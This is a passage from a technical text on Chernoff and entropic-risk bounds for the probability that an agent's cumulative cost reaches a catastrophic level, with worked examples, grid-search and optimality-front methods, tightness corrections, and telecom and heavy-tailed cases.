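Choosing θ by replacing ρ(θ) with its small-θ approximation, the mean plus θ/2 times the variance, can give a loose bound. The approximation makes the best θ equal to (c − mean)/variance, which is exactly right for a normally distributed cost. In the running example, this θ is 10/4.75, or about 2.105, and the exact bound at that θ is 0.45. This bound is valid but 500 times larger than the best one.

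The condition has a solution only if c lies between the mean cost and the largest possible cost. If c is at or below the mean, the bound is at least 1 for every positive θ. If c equals the largest possible cost, the bound keeps falling as θ grows and approaches the exact probability. For example, the three-step machine in the previous section has a total cost of at most 2. Its bound on the probability of a total of 2 is 0.32 at e^θ = 2 and 0.0515 at e^θ = 100, while the exact probability is 0.05.

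For the one-state process that continues with probability 0.9, M(θ) is infinite once θ reaches about 0.105. The tilted mean equals 100 at θ = log 1.1, or about 0.095, and using this θ lowers the bound from the earlier 0.00094 to 0.00080.

### Units and risk preferences

θ has units of one over cost, so its value depends on the unit of cost. If each costly step in the running example loses 1,000 dollars, then a θ of 1.21 per costly step is 0.00121 per dollar. Using 1.21 per dollar instead gives a useless bound. The Chernoff bound doesn't depend on the unit, because minimising over θ compensates for any change of scale.

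A decision-maker who keeps θ fixed has no such protection. Hau and colleagues point out that switching from dollars to cents with the same θ can reverse a preference. Suppose θ = 0.1 and the choice is between a sure cost of 1.20 dollars and an even chance of paying 2 dollars or nothing. In dollars, the gamble's entropic value is 1.05, so the gamble is better. In cents, its value is about 193, which is higher than the sure cost of 120, so the sure cost is better.

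The best θ for a bound depends on the cost distribution and the catastrophic level, not on anyone's preferences. Much of the literature, however, treats θ as a description of someone's attitude to risk. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which adapts a tree-search planning method to entropic risk, describes the parameter as a trade-off between expected performance and risk aversion. Setting θ this way is sensible when choosing between policies, but it is usually wrong when computing a bound.

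For the same agent, the best θ is about 0.75 for a catastrophic level of 10, 1.21 for 15 and 1.56 for 20. If a person's preferences correspond to θ = 0.5, the bound at a level of 10 is only slightly looser, at 0.16 instead of 0.13. At a level of 20, it is 0.0011 instead of 8.5 × 10⁻⁷, about 1,300 times as large. A more cautious person, with a larger θ, doesn't always get a tighter bound either, since the bound at θ = 3 is useless.

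A preset θ corresponds to some cost level, though perhaps not the intended one. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), which applies exponential weighting to the losses of machine-learning models, notes that minimising the exponential average at a fixed tilt is approximately equivalent to minimising the probability of exceeding a level that depends on the tilt. In the running example, θ = 0.5 gives a tilted mean of about 8, so it is the best parameter for bounding the chance of reaching a cost of 8. The agent reaches that cost in about 13% of episodes, which is too often to count as a rare catastrophe.

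The planner and the person who computes the bound can use different values of θ. An agent may choose its actions with θ = 0.5 because that value reflects its owner's attitude to risk. Once the policy is fixed, anyone can compute its M(θ) at other values and use the one that gives the tightest bound.

### Trying many values of θ

If M(θ) is known exactly, we can compute the bound for many values of θ and keep the smallest. Every bound holds for the same probability, so the smallest does too. If M(θ) is estimated from sampled episodes, a bound can be wrong by chance, and the usual statistical objection to picking the best of many results applies.

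A coarse search for θ can therefore loosen the bound but not invalidate it, and a certificate needs to contain just one θ, however it was found. Rounding e^θ to a convenient fraction or whole number for the checker also loosens the bound only a little. With e^θ = 3, the bound in the running example is about 0.00096, which is 8% above the minimum.

For a given small probability α, the bound also gives a cost level that the agent reaches with probability at most α. Setting exp(−θ(c − ρ(θ))) equal to α and solving for c gives the level ρ(θ) + (1/θ) log(1/α). The smallest such level over all positive θ is the entropic value-at-risk, which *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid, 2012) introduced. It is an upper bound on both the value-at-risk, which is the corresponding quantile of the cost, and the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost in the worst fraction α of episodes. In the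 running example with α = 0.01, the entropic value-at-risk is about 12.84, so the total reaches 13 in at most 1% of episodes. Under the exact distribution, the total reaches even 12 in only 0.43% of episodes. Unlike the entropic value at a fixed θ, the entropic value-at-risk scales with the unit of cost, so changing dollars to cents multiplies it by 100 and leaves every comparison the same.

### Choosing the policy as well

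If the planner can also choose the policy, they minimise exp(−θc)M(θ) over both the policy and θ > 0. For each θ, the backward recursion with a minimum over actions finds the best policy, which depends only on the current state and the step. Repeating this for many values of θ and keeping the smallest value of exp(−θc)M(θ) gives a policy and a bound for any agent that follows it.

Bisection no longer works, because the minimum of several convex functions can have several local minima. (For an untrusted agent, the bound uses the maximum over policies, and a maximum of convex functions is still convex.) Suppose the planner in the running example could switch to another policy that incurs a single loss of 20 with probability 0.0001 and no loss otherwise.

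| | 100-step policy | Single-loss policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best θ | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| Smallest bound | 0.00089 | 0.00175 |
| Exact exceedance probability | 0.000136 | 0.0001 |
| Values of θ at which M(θ) is the lower of the two | 0.71 to 2.28 | below 0.71 and above 2.28 |

A search that starts near zero and stops at the first minimum would end at θ = 0.52, with a bound twice as large as necessary. A full search finds the 100-step policy, but that policy is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Minimising the bound over policies therefore gives the best guarantee of this kind, but not necessarily the safest policy.

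Marthe and colleagues prove how fine a grid of θ values must be to find nearly the smallest bound. In cost notation, they set the catastrophic level at 0 and consider episodes of H steps whose total lies between −H and H. They assume that there is some level a above 0 that the total reaches with probability at least p under every policy. A grid from 0 to log(1/p)/a with a step of 2 log(1 + ε)/H then finds a policy and a bound at most 1 + ε times the smallest that any policy and any θ can give. The argument has two parts:

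1. Episodes that reach a contribute at least p exp(θa) to the exponential moment. Above θ = log(1/p)/a this contribution exceeds 1, so the bound is useless and the grid can stop there.
2. Changing θ by some amount h changes exp(θC) by a factor of at most exp(hH). The best θ is at most half a step from a grid value, and half a step is log(1 + ε)/H, so the bound at that grid value is at most 1 + ε times the minimum.

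The backward recursion runs once for each grid value, or about H log(1/p)/(2a log(1 + ε)) times in total. The assumption about a and p keeps the grid finite. Without it, the bound for some policy might keep falling as θ grows.

The guarantee is conservative. In the running example, the total cost ranges from 15 below the catastrophic level to 85 above it, so 85 replaces H. The total reaches 100 with probability 0.05¹⁰⁰, which limits the grid to values of θ below about 3.52. An accuracy of 1% then requires a step of 0.00023, or about 15,000 grid values.

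Convexity allows a much coarser grid. At the best combination of policy and θ, the slope of that policy's log-bound is zero. The log-bound's second derivative is a variance, which can't exceed r²/4 if the total varies over a range of length r. At a distance h from the best θ, the bound is therefore at most exp(h²r²/8) times the minimum, so a step of 2√(8 log(1 + ε))/r is enough. In the running example this step is 0.0056, which reduces the grid to about 625 values. The saving grows as ε shrinks, because for small ε the step is now proportional to √ε.

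For the inverse problem of finding the policy with the best entropic value-at-risk, Hau and colleagues use values of θ equally spaced in 1/θ, so the grid is finer at small θ. Their method guarantees a result within a chosen distance of the optimum. In experiments on five small decision problems, 20 to 50 values were typically enough, and each problem took less than seven seconds on a laptop.

Hau and colleagues' comparisons show how much the choice of θ can matter. They scored each policy by the entropic value-at-risk of its return, where higher is better. A uniform grid with the same number of θ values did about as well as their method on four problems, but on one inventory problem it scored 43.2 and their method scored 67.4. A single preset θ of 0.5 scored 50.7 on that problem, and on a problem about swimming against a current it scored 217, compared with 303 for their method. They chose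 0.5 arbitrarily because they know of no general method for matching a risk parameter to a given probability. On a machine-replacement problem, their method scored −6.73, slightly worse than the −6.53 of the policy with the best mean return. An exactly optimal policy couldn't score lower than another policy, so this shortfall shows the method's approximation error.

Su and colleagues extend the grid method to processes that run until they reach an end state. The total may then have no upper limit, so there is no ready formula for the smallest grid value. Their algorithm keeps halving a starting value until the best entropic value is close enough to the best mean. The user sets the probability α, and the algorithm finds the matching θ. They tested it on a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68 and stops at a capital of 7 or when broke. When α is 0.2, the best policy is to quit at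 once. When α is 0.4, the gambler bets one unit at a time and quits on reaching a capital of 1. When α is 0.9, the gambler makes larger bets and sometimes goes broke.

### The policies that are best for some θ

A fine grid wastes effort because neighbouring values of θ usually lead to the same policy. Marthe and colleagues prove that only finitely many policies are needed to cover every θ, and they call this set the optimality front. The proof uses the fact that each policy's M(θ) is a finite sum of exponentials. Two different such sums can be equal at only finitely many θ, so the best policy can change only finitely often. Each policy in the front is best on one or more intervals of θ. For example, the single-loss policy above is best at both small and large θ.

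Breakpoints are the values of the risk parameter at which the best policy changes. If the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn at random from continuous distributions, the policy almost surely changes its action in only one state at one step at a breakpoint.

To locate the breakpoints, Marthe and colleagues use a procedure called FindBreaks, which skips the stretches of θ where no change is possible. For a single decision in cost notation, it works as follows:

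1. Compute the entropic value of each action at the current θ, and find the gap between the best action and the runner-up.
2. Divide the gap by the range of possible costs and multiply by θ. The best action can't change until θ has moved by at least this much, so jump that far ahead. (At θ = 0, the jump is eight times the gap divided by the square of the range.)
3. Near a breakpoint the gap approaches zero and so do the jumps. Use a small minimum step there until the best action changes.

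The jump is safe because, when θ increases by h, an action's log M(θ) rises by at least h times the smallest possible cost and at most h times the largest. The difference between two actions therefore shrinks by at most h times the range of costs. The minimum step limits the accuracy, since the procedure could miss two changes very close together.

One test case for FindBreaks has two actions. In terms of costs, the first action costs 1 with probability one half, and the second costs 2 with probability 0.01. The second has the lower mean and remains better as θ increases until (1 + e^θ)/2 equals 0.99 + 0.01e^(2θ), at e^θ = 49, or θ ≈ 3.89. A uniform grid from 0 to 8 with a step of 0.01 needs 800 evaluations to find this breakpoint, whereas FindBreaks needed 22.

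The full algorithm, DOLFIN (Distributional Optimality Front Iteration), applies FindBreaks at each step of the decision process, from last to first. It starts at the last step with one interval of θ. For each state, interval and action, it computes the probability distribution of the remaining total, and FindBreaks divides the interval wherever the best action changes. The algorithm then moves back one step and repeats this on the smaller intervals. After processing the first step, it has the whole front, up to the chosen accuracy, and the distribution of the total for every policy in it.

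The running time depends on the number of breakpoints. The theoretical limit on that number grows exponentially with the number of states and steps, but Marthe and colleagues found far fewer breakpoints in practice. In random problems with a single decision, the average rose only from 1.25 to 2.36 as the number of actions grew from 5 to 50.

The planner can also compute the actual exceedance probability of every policy in the front and choose the policy with the lowest probability, rather than the one with the smallest bound. In the two-policy example, this selects the single-loss policy. This method requires the distribution of the total, which DOLFIN stores. With the exact distribution, the planner doesn't need the bound and uses the exponential moment only to produce a short list of good candidates. When the total can take so many values that storing its distribution is impractical, the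 planner has to approximate the distribution or go back to the bound.

### How well the chosen policies perform

Marthe and colleagues tested both approaches on a shop that stocks a single product. The shop has room for 10 items, starts empty and operates for 10 steps. At each step it can order items for 3 plus 2 per item, and it pays 1 for each item already in stock. Demand is the number of heads in 10 fair coin flips, and each sale brings in 4. The bad event is a total return at or below a threshold T, which they set at various fractions of the best achievable mean return. One run of DOLFIN found 20 policies in the front.

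The table gives the actual probability of the bad event under each method's policy, not the bound on that probability.

| How the policy was chosen | T = 0.25 of best mean | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability in the front | 1.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.40 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00326 | 0.0391 | 0.0878 |
| Smallest bound | 2.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.18 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00328 | 0.0391 | 0.0878 |
| Highest mean return | 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.24 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00573 | 0.0462 | 0.0977 |
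| Threshold criterion applied step by step | 0.00154 | 0.00837 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimum using the running total | 6.29 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.85 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0165 | 0.0447 |

At the lowest threshold, minimising the bound cuts the probability to about a fifth of its value under the highest-mean policy. Choosing directly from the front nearly halves the remaining probability. For the more common events in the last two columns, the two entropic methods achieve the same probabilities and improve on the highest-mean policy by only 10% to 15%.

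The last row shows what the planner gives up by using policies that ignore the running total. The optimum is 20 times lower than the best value from any policy in the front at the lowest threshold, and about 2 times lower at the highest. At a given step and stock level, each policy in the front orders the same amount however close the shop already is to the threshold, so searching more values of θ can't close this gap.

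The other test, Cliff, is a grid on which an agent tries to reach a goal quickly without falling off a cliff. A random direction replaces the agent's chosen move with a probability that the paper gives as 0.3 in the main text and 0.1 in the appendix. An episode has 15 steps, falling gives a reward of −0.5, and reaching the goal gives between 0.5 and 1, depending on how soon the agent arrives. Rewards come only when the agent falls or reaches the goal, so tracking the running total as well as the agent's position doesn't improve the policy. Here the best policy in the front matches the true optimum.

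| How the policy was chosen | Probability of falling | Probability of not reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability in the front | 0.0372 | 0.0465 |
| Smallest bound | 0.0338 | 0.0467 |
| Highest mean return | 0.0450 | 0.0484 |
| Threshold criterion applied step by step | 1 | 1 |
| Optimum | 0.0372 | 0.0465 |

The figures for falling can't all be right, because the policy with the smallest bound appears to do better than the optimum. The figures for not reaching the goal are consistent, but the differences between the first three methods are small.

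Extreme risk aversion can also make an agent stop pursuing its goal. In Cliff, an agent with a moderately high θ takes a longer route away from the edge. At θ = 10, there is a position from which it prefers to stay away from the cliff and no longer tries to reach the goal. This behaviour is very safe if the catastrophe is a fall, but it makes the catastrophe almost certain if the catastrophe is a failure to reach the goal.

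## How loose the bound is when many small costs add up

The looseness ratio, the bound divided by the true exceedance probability, is 99 at θ = 0.5 in the running example. The best θ makes the bound about 15 times smaller, but it is still about 6.5 times the true probability (0.00089 versus 0.000136). When the total consists of many small independent costs, this remaining factor is predictable.

### Where the exponential lies above the event

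The exceedance probability is the mean of a function that equals 1 when C is at least c and 0 otherwise. The fixed-θ bound is the mean of exp(θ(C − c)), which equals that function at C = c and is larger everywhere else, because it is positive below c and greater than 1 above c. The table shows the effect in the running example at the best θ, about 1.21.

| Total cost | Probability | Yes-or-no function | Exponential | Contribution to the bound |
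|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.0000056 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.000039 |
| 14 | 0.00033 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.000098 |
| 15 | 0.000099 | 1 | 1 | 0.000099 |
| 16 | 0.000028 | 1 | 3.35 | 0.000093 |
| 20 | 0.000000084 | 1 | 424 | 0.000036 |

Totals below 15 contribute 0.00041 to the bound, although none of them is catastrophic. Totals above 15 contribute 0.00038, about ten times their true probability of 0.000037. A larger θ would reduce the excess below 15 and increase the excess above it. At the best θ, a change in either direction increases one excess by more than it reduces the other.

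### The exponent is right

Cramér's theorem covers an episode of n independent steps with the same cost distribution, where the catastrophic level grows in proportion to n. Let c = nμ, where μ is a fixed cost per step that is higher than the mean. Let m(θ) be the mean of exp(θ × cost) for a single step, and let

I(μ) = the largest value of θμ − log m(θ) over all positive θ.

Since M(θ) is m(θ) raised to the power n, the Chernoff bound is exactly exp(−nI(μ)). The theorem states that

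(1/n) log Pr(C ≥ nμ) → −I(μ) as n grows.

The true probability therefore falls at the same exponential rate as the bound. For steps that cost 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise,

I(μ) = μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.05 and μ = 0.15 this is 0.07025, which gives the running example's bound of exp(−7.025).

The theorem does not capture factors that change more slowly than exponentially, because dividing the logarithm by n makes them vanish in the limit. If the example had 1,000 steps and a catastrophic level of 150, the bound would be about 3.1 × 10⁻³¹ and the true probability about 1.6 × 10⁻³². Written as powers of e, these have exponents of −70.2 and −73.2, which differ by only 4%, but the ratio of the bound to the true probability rises from 6.5 to about 20.

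### The missing factor

Bahadur and Rao (1960) worked out this factor in *On Deviations of the Sample Mean*. The tilted distribution shows where it comes from. It gives a total x the probability Pr(C = x) exp(θx)/M(θ). Solving for Pr(C = x) and adding over all totals x of at least c gives an exact identity:

Pr(C ≥ c) = M(θ) exp(−θc) × the tilted mean of [exp(−θ(C − c)) if C ≥ c, and 0 otherwise].

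The part before the multiplication sign is the fixed-θ bound, so the tilted mean after it is the factor the bound leaves out. To estimate this mean, let θ* be the best risk parameter and s the standard deviation of C under the tilted distribution at θ*.

1. At θ* the tilted mean of C is c. With many small independent costs, the tilted distribution is close to normal, so its density near c is about 1/(s√(2π)).
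2. Above c, exp(−θ*(C − c)) falls from 1 towards zero over a distance of about 1/θ*. If s is much larger than this distance, the density hardly changes over it.
3. The missing factor is then approximately the density times the area under the exponential, which is 1/θ*.

For costs that vary continuously, this gives

Pr(C ≥ c) ≈ Chernoff bound / (θ* s √(2π)).

If the possible totals are a fixed distance d apart, a sum replaces the area in the last step. Györfi, Harremoës and Tusnády (2012), in *Some Refinements of Large Deviation Tail Probabilities*, state both versions. In the present notation, the one for evenly spaced totals is

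Pr(C ≥ c) ≈ Chernoff bound × d / (s √(2π) (1 − exp(−θ*d))).

In the running example, d is 1, s is √12.75 or about 3.57, and 1 − exp(−θ*) is 40/57 or about 0.70. The formula divides the bound by 6.28 and gives about 0.000142, which is 4% above the exact probability. The continuous version would give 0.000082, which is 40% too low. Györfi and colleagues also derive a refinement that approximates the probability by the tail of a normal distribution at an adjusted point. It gives 0.0001361 here, compared with the exact value of 0.0001359.

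The formula for evenly spaced totals requires c to be a total that can occur. A catastrophic level of 14.3, for example, should first be rounded up to 15, since any whole-number total that reaches 14.3 also reaches 15. Rounding up also lowers the uncorrected bound, from 0.0020 to 0.00089.

If μ stays fixed, the looseness ratio grows with the square root of the number of steps, because s does. This is why ten times as many steps raised it from 6.5 to about 20. A ratio of 6.5 matters less in practice than it may seem. Lowering the chance of a costly step from 5% to about 4.2% would bring the Chernoff bound down to 0.000136. Raising the catastrophic level from 15 to 17 would also be enough, since the bound there is 0.000068.

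For a normally distributed total, how loose the bound is depends only on x, the number of standard deviations by which c exceeds the mean. The Chernoff bound is exp(−x²/2), and by the correction formula this is about x√(2π) times the true probability.

| x | Chernoff bound | True probability | Looseness ratio | x√(2π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.00135 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 13.0 | 12.5 |
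| 6 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 15.4 | 15.0 |

Pinelis (2010), in *An asymptotically Gaussian bound on the Rademacher tails*, concludes from the normal case that any exponential bound on sums of independent quantities must miss a factor of order 1/x. It quotes the statistician Bradley Efron's view that a bound of this form is "not sharp enough to be useful in practice". Whether such a bound is sharp enough depends on the purpose. A factor of 13 matters a great deal when setting the threshold of a statistical test, but much less when comparing a bound of one in a billion with a requirement of one in a million.

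Treating the total cost as normally distributed is not a safe way to avoid the missing factor. Virtamo's lecture notes *Teletraffic Theory / Burst level* use this approximation to estimate how often the traffic on a communications link exceeds its capacity. In the running example, it gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 1/60 of the true probability, because the number of costly steps has a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

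The one-state process that continues with probability 0.9 has a larger looseness ratio. For a catastrophic level c of 100, the Chernoff bound is 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ and the exact probability is 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, a ratio of 27. The ratio is roughly 0.27c, so it doubles when c doubles. The number of steps is random, and the tilted distribution keeps its skewed geometric shape as c grows instead of becoming normal. Its standard deviation is almost equal to its mean of 100. The correction formula has no justification in this case, although it happens to give 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, 19% too high. As c grows, this error levels off at about 8%. The looseness ratio can be far larger when one rare loss is enough to cause the catastrophe.

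### Which corrections are proven bounds

Bahadur and Rao's formula is a limit theorem. For evenly spaced totals, its relative error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, but the theorem doesn't bound the error for any particular n. The corrected value could therefore be below the true probability, so the formula alone can't support a certificate. Pinelis notes that limit theorems in general guarantee that an inequality holds once n is large enough, without specifying how large n must be.

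Zhu, Li and Hayashi (2022), in *Nearly Tight Universal Bounds for the Binomial Tail Probabilities*, prove inequalities that apply to the number of costly steps among n independent steps with equal probabilities. Their inequalities are for the lower tail, but they can be applied to the upper tail by counting the steps without a cost. The total reaches 15 exactly when at most 85 of the 100 steps have no cost. Combining two of the inequalities proves that the corrected value of 0.000142 is an upper bound, and that the corrected value is also an upper bound at any other whole-number level above the mean and below n.

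The sharpest formulas from Zhu and colleagues put the running example's probability between 0.0001357 and 0.0001372. They prove that these upper and lower bounds never differ by more than a factor of 89/44, about 2.02. They also point out that the looseness ratio of the Chernoff bound can be arbitrarily large.

Talagrand (1995), in *The Missing Factor in Hoeffding's Inequality*, proved a correction for sums of independent bounded quantities that may have different distributions. It multiplies the Chernoff bound by

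Θ(x) + (constant × B/σ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the total, x is again the number of standard deviations between the mean and c, and B limits the size of each step's deviation from its mean. Θ(x) is the missing factor for a normal distribution, so Θ(3) is 1/8.2, or about 0.12. The result is a true upper bound for x up to some multiple of σ/B, but neither that multiple nor the constant in the formula has a stated value, so the theorem doesn't give a numerical bound.

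*Sharp large deviation probabilities for sums of independent bounded random variables* (Fan, Grama and Liu, 2012) gives explicit constants and a matching lower bound. If no step's cost differs from its mean by more than 1, the second term is at most 3.08/σ for x up to 0.1σ. A version with a larger constant extends to x = 0.606σ. The running example is well outside both ranges, with σ = 2.18 and x = 4.6, or about 2.1σ.

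The correction works for long episodes and levels relatively close to the mean. With 20,000 steps and the same 5% chance of a cost, σ is 30.8. At three standard deviations above the mean, the multiplier is 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22. Multiplying the Chernoff bound by 0.22 makes it about 4.5 times smaller, although the full looseness ratio is about 8.

Pinelis proves another explicit bound, for sums of terms that are each equally likely to be a given number or its negative. The terms can have different sizes. At five standard deviations, this bound is 9.0 × 10⁻⁷, while exp(−x²/2) gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. These corrections all assume that the steps are independent, but an agent's costs often aren't independent from step to step.

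### Costs that depend on one another

Suppose the costs in the running example come in clusters. After a costly step, the next step is costly with probability 1/2, and after a free step it is costly with probability 1/38. If the first step is costly with probability 5%, then on average 5% of steps are still costly and the mean total is still 5. The exact probability that the total reaches 15 is now 1.74%, about 128 times as high as before.

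The backward recursion accounts for the clustering. The best θ falls to about 0.35 and the Chernoff bound is 0.115, so the looseness ratio is 6.6, almost the same as with independent steps. Wrongly assuming independence does more harm here than the looseness of the inequality, because it gives 0.00089, which is about 20 times lower than the true probability and therefore not an upper bound.

When costs depend on the state of a Markov chain (a process whose next state depends only on the current one), m(θ) is replaced by λ(θ), the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix after each probability is multiplied by exp(θ × cost of the next state). Over many steps, M(θ) is approximately a constant times λ(θ)ⁿ. The exponent in Cramér's theorem becomes the largest value of θμ − log λ(θ).

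Moulos and Anantharam (2019), in *Optimal Chernoff and Hoeffding Bounds for Finite State Markov Chains*, set out the corresponding correction. For costs that vary continuously, the probability is approximately

v × exp(−n × exponent) / (θ* s √(2π)),

where s² is n times the second derivative of log λ at θ*. The new factor v depends on the starting state and comes from the eigenvector that belongs to λ(θ*). Kontoyiannis and Meyn's *Spectral Theory and Limit Theorems for Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* contains similar results for a broader class of chains, including a version for evenly spaced totals. In the clustered example, the exact probability of reaching 15 is 2.8% if the step before the episode was costly and 1.7% if it was free. The starting state changes the probability by a constant factor but doesn't affect the exponential rate.

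Moulos and Anantharam also prove an upper bound of K × exp(−n × exponent) for any finite number of steps n, under mild conditions on the possible transitions. K depends on the chain and its costs but not on n or the catastrophic level. For independent steps, K is 1 and this is the ordinary Chernoff bound. If every transition has a positive probability, K is at most the largest ratio between the probabilities of entering the same state from two different states. In the clustered example this ratio is (1/2)/(1/38) = 19, so the bound becomes 19 × 0.118, or about 2.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

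The backward recursion computes M(θ) for the actual 100 steps and the actual start, so its bound of 0.115 needs no extra constant. The eigenvalue is more useful when n is so large that the recursion is slow. For such cases, Watanabe and Hayashi's *Finite-length Analysis on Tail probability for Markov Chain* (2014) derives upper and lower bounds whose computing time doesn't grow with n.

### Evidence from telecommunications

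In the 1990s, engineers planning Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM) networks needed to bound very small probabilities of this kind. ATM sends data from many sources over a shared link in small cells. If too many sources transmit at once, cells are lost, and the networks were meant to keep the probability of loss around 10⁻⁹. *Effective bandwidth and admission control* (Girard, 2023) describes the method engineers developed to decide how many sources a link could accept.

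The method assigns each source an effective bandwidth, and the link accepts sources as long as these add up to no more than a set limit. In one definition, a source's effective bandwidth is the entropic value of its random transmission rate. For a link of capacity c and a target probability α, the limit is c − (1/θ) log(1/α). This rule is the fixed-θ bound rearranged. It never accepts too many independent sources, but Girard finds that it can be very conservative and that the result depends strongly on θ.

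In one of Girard's examples, a link has capacity 20, the target probability is 1%, and one type of source has Poisson demand with mean 0.5. If the link carries only this type, the exact distribution allows 22 sources before the chance of reaching capacity exceeds 1%, while the Chernoff bound allows only 18. Even with the best θ, the bound's looseness therefore wastes about a fifth of the link's usable capacity.

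Much of the ATM literature used a cruder approximation for links with a buffer, where cells wait in a queue. For large b, the probability that the queue exceeds length b is roughly Ae^(−δb), where δ is the decay rate and A is a constant. The approximation set A to 1. Choudhury, Lucantoni and Whitt tested it against an exact numerical algorithm in *Squeezing the most out of ATM* (1996).

With many sources burstier than a Poisson process (in which arrivals occur independently at a constant average rate), the approximation could overestimate small loss probabilities by several orders of magnitude. In one example that Choudhury and colleagues considered realistic, the network could support twice as many sources as the approximation allowed. With sources less bursty than Poisson, the approximation could greatly underestimate the probability of loss.

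In *Large deviations, the shape of the loss curve, and economies of scale*, Botvich and Duffield (1994) attribute the large errors to the neglected constant A, which can shrink or grow exponentially with the number of sources. If each source multiplied A by 0.9, for example, 100 sources would make it about 0.000027, and setting it to 1 would overestimate the probability by a factor of almost 40,000. They prove that, under their conditions, positive correlation between a source's traffic at different times can't cause an underestimate when there are many sources and long queues. They replace the decay rate with a function computed from exponential moments over every finite period. Duffield's earlier *Rigorous Bounds for Loss Probabilities in Multiplexers of Discrete Heterogeneous Markovian Sources* derives exponential upper bounds that hold at every queue length.

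These errors of several orders of magnitude come from discarding A, so they don't measure the looseness of a bound computed from the full exponential moment. An estimate based only on the decay rate can be accurate without being a bound. For the one-state process, the decay rate alone gives a probability of reaching 100 of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. This is much closer to the true 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ than the Chernoff bound of 8.0 × 10⁻⁴, but it is too low to be an upper bound.

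## Rare large losses and how to handle them

When many small costs add up, the Chernoff bound is typically too high by a factor of about ten. When one rare loss can cause the catastrophe by itself, the bound can be too high by a factor of thousands, and for some cost distributions the method gives no bound. If costs are never negative, three repairs recover most of the lost tightness.

### A one-in-a-million loss

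Suppose an episode costs nothing except that, with probability ε = 10⁻⁶, it incurs a single loss of 2c. Then M(θ) = 1 − ε + ε exp(2θc), and the fixed-θ bound is

(1 − ε) exp(−θc) + ε exp(θc).

The first term falls as θ grows and the second rises, but their product is always ε(1 − ε). Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the Chernoff bound is 2√(ε(1 − ε)), or about 0.002. The true probability is 0.000001, so the bound is about 2,000 times too high. This factor is roughly 2/√ε, so it grows as the loss gets rarer. For a one-in-a-billion loss it is about 63,000.

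The first term comes from the episodes with zero cost, because each still adds exp(0) = 1 to the average. The second arises because the loss exceeds the catastrophic level by c, which at the best θ multiplies the loss's weight by 1,000.

The overshoot matters more for larger losses. The table varies the size of the loss and holds its probability at one in a million. The last column previews the first repair.

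| Size of the loss | True probability | Chernoff bound | After subtracting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 2c | 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |
| 10c | 0.000001 | 0.35 | 0.00001 |
| 100c | 0.000001 | 0.92 | 0.0001 |

### When there is no bound at all

A cost is heavy-tailed if its exponential moment is infinite for every positive θ. Suppose a loss X exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Losses above x contribute at least exp(θx)/x³ to M(θ), the mean of exp(θX). This bound grows without limit as x increases, however small θ is, so M(θ) is infinite. The one-state process in the earlier sections is not heavy-tailed, because its M(θ) is finite for small θ.

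*Sharp Concentration Results for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Bakhshizadeh, Maleki and de la Pena, 2020) notes that Cramér's theorem does not help in this case either. In control engineering, *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues, 2021) objects to exponential costs because they rule out many heavy-tailed or skewed disturbances, which are the riskiest. It instead limits a variance-like measure of the cost, which requires only that the disturbances have a finite fourth moment.

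A modeller can make M(θ) finite by capping the losses, but the bound then depends on the cap. In the table above, raising the cap from 2c to 100c increases the bound from 0.002 to 0.92 but leaves the true probability unchanged.

These failures arise because one step can account for almost all of a large total. This is usually how large totals occur with heavy tails, and *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) describes it as the principle of a single big jump. With light tails, a large total usually comes from many steps that each cost somewhat more than normal. The note shows that a single big jump can also happen without heavy tails. The one-in-a-million loss is an example, since its exponential moment is finite for every θ.

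To compare the repairs, we extend the running example so that each episode also incurs an independent loss of 30 with probability 0.00001. The true exceedance probability rises only from 0.000136 to 0.000146. The new exponential moment is the old one multiplied by 0.99999 + 0.00001e^(30θ). The best θ falls from 1.21 to 0.35, and the Chernoff bound rises from 0.00089 to 0.057, which is 390 times the true probability.

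### Subtracting one

If the total cost C is never negative, exp(θC) is never below 1, so exp(θC) − 1 is never negative. Markov's inequality therefore applies to it, and C reaches c exactly when exp(θC) − 1 reaches exp(θc) − 1. This gives

Pr(C ≥ c) ≤ (M(θ) − 1)/(exp(θc) − 1).

Subtracting 1 from the numerator and denominator of the fixed-θ bound gives a smaller bound whenever the fixed-θ bound is below 1. As θ approaches zero, this smaller bound approaches E[C]/c, the bound that Markov's inequality gives for the cost itself.

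This bound is the best possible given only one value of M(θ) and the fact that costs are nonnegative. Suppose the bound equals p, with p < 1, and consider an agent whose total cost is c with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its exponential moment is 1 − p + p exp(θc), which equals the given M(θ), so this agent attains the bound.

For the one-in-a-million loss of 2c, the new bound is ε(exp(θc) + 1). It falls toward 0.000002, twice the true probability, as θ approaches zero.

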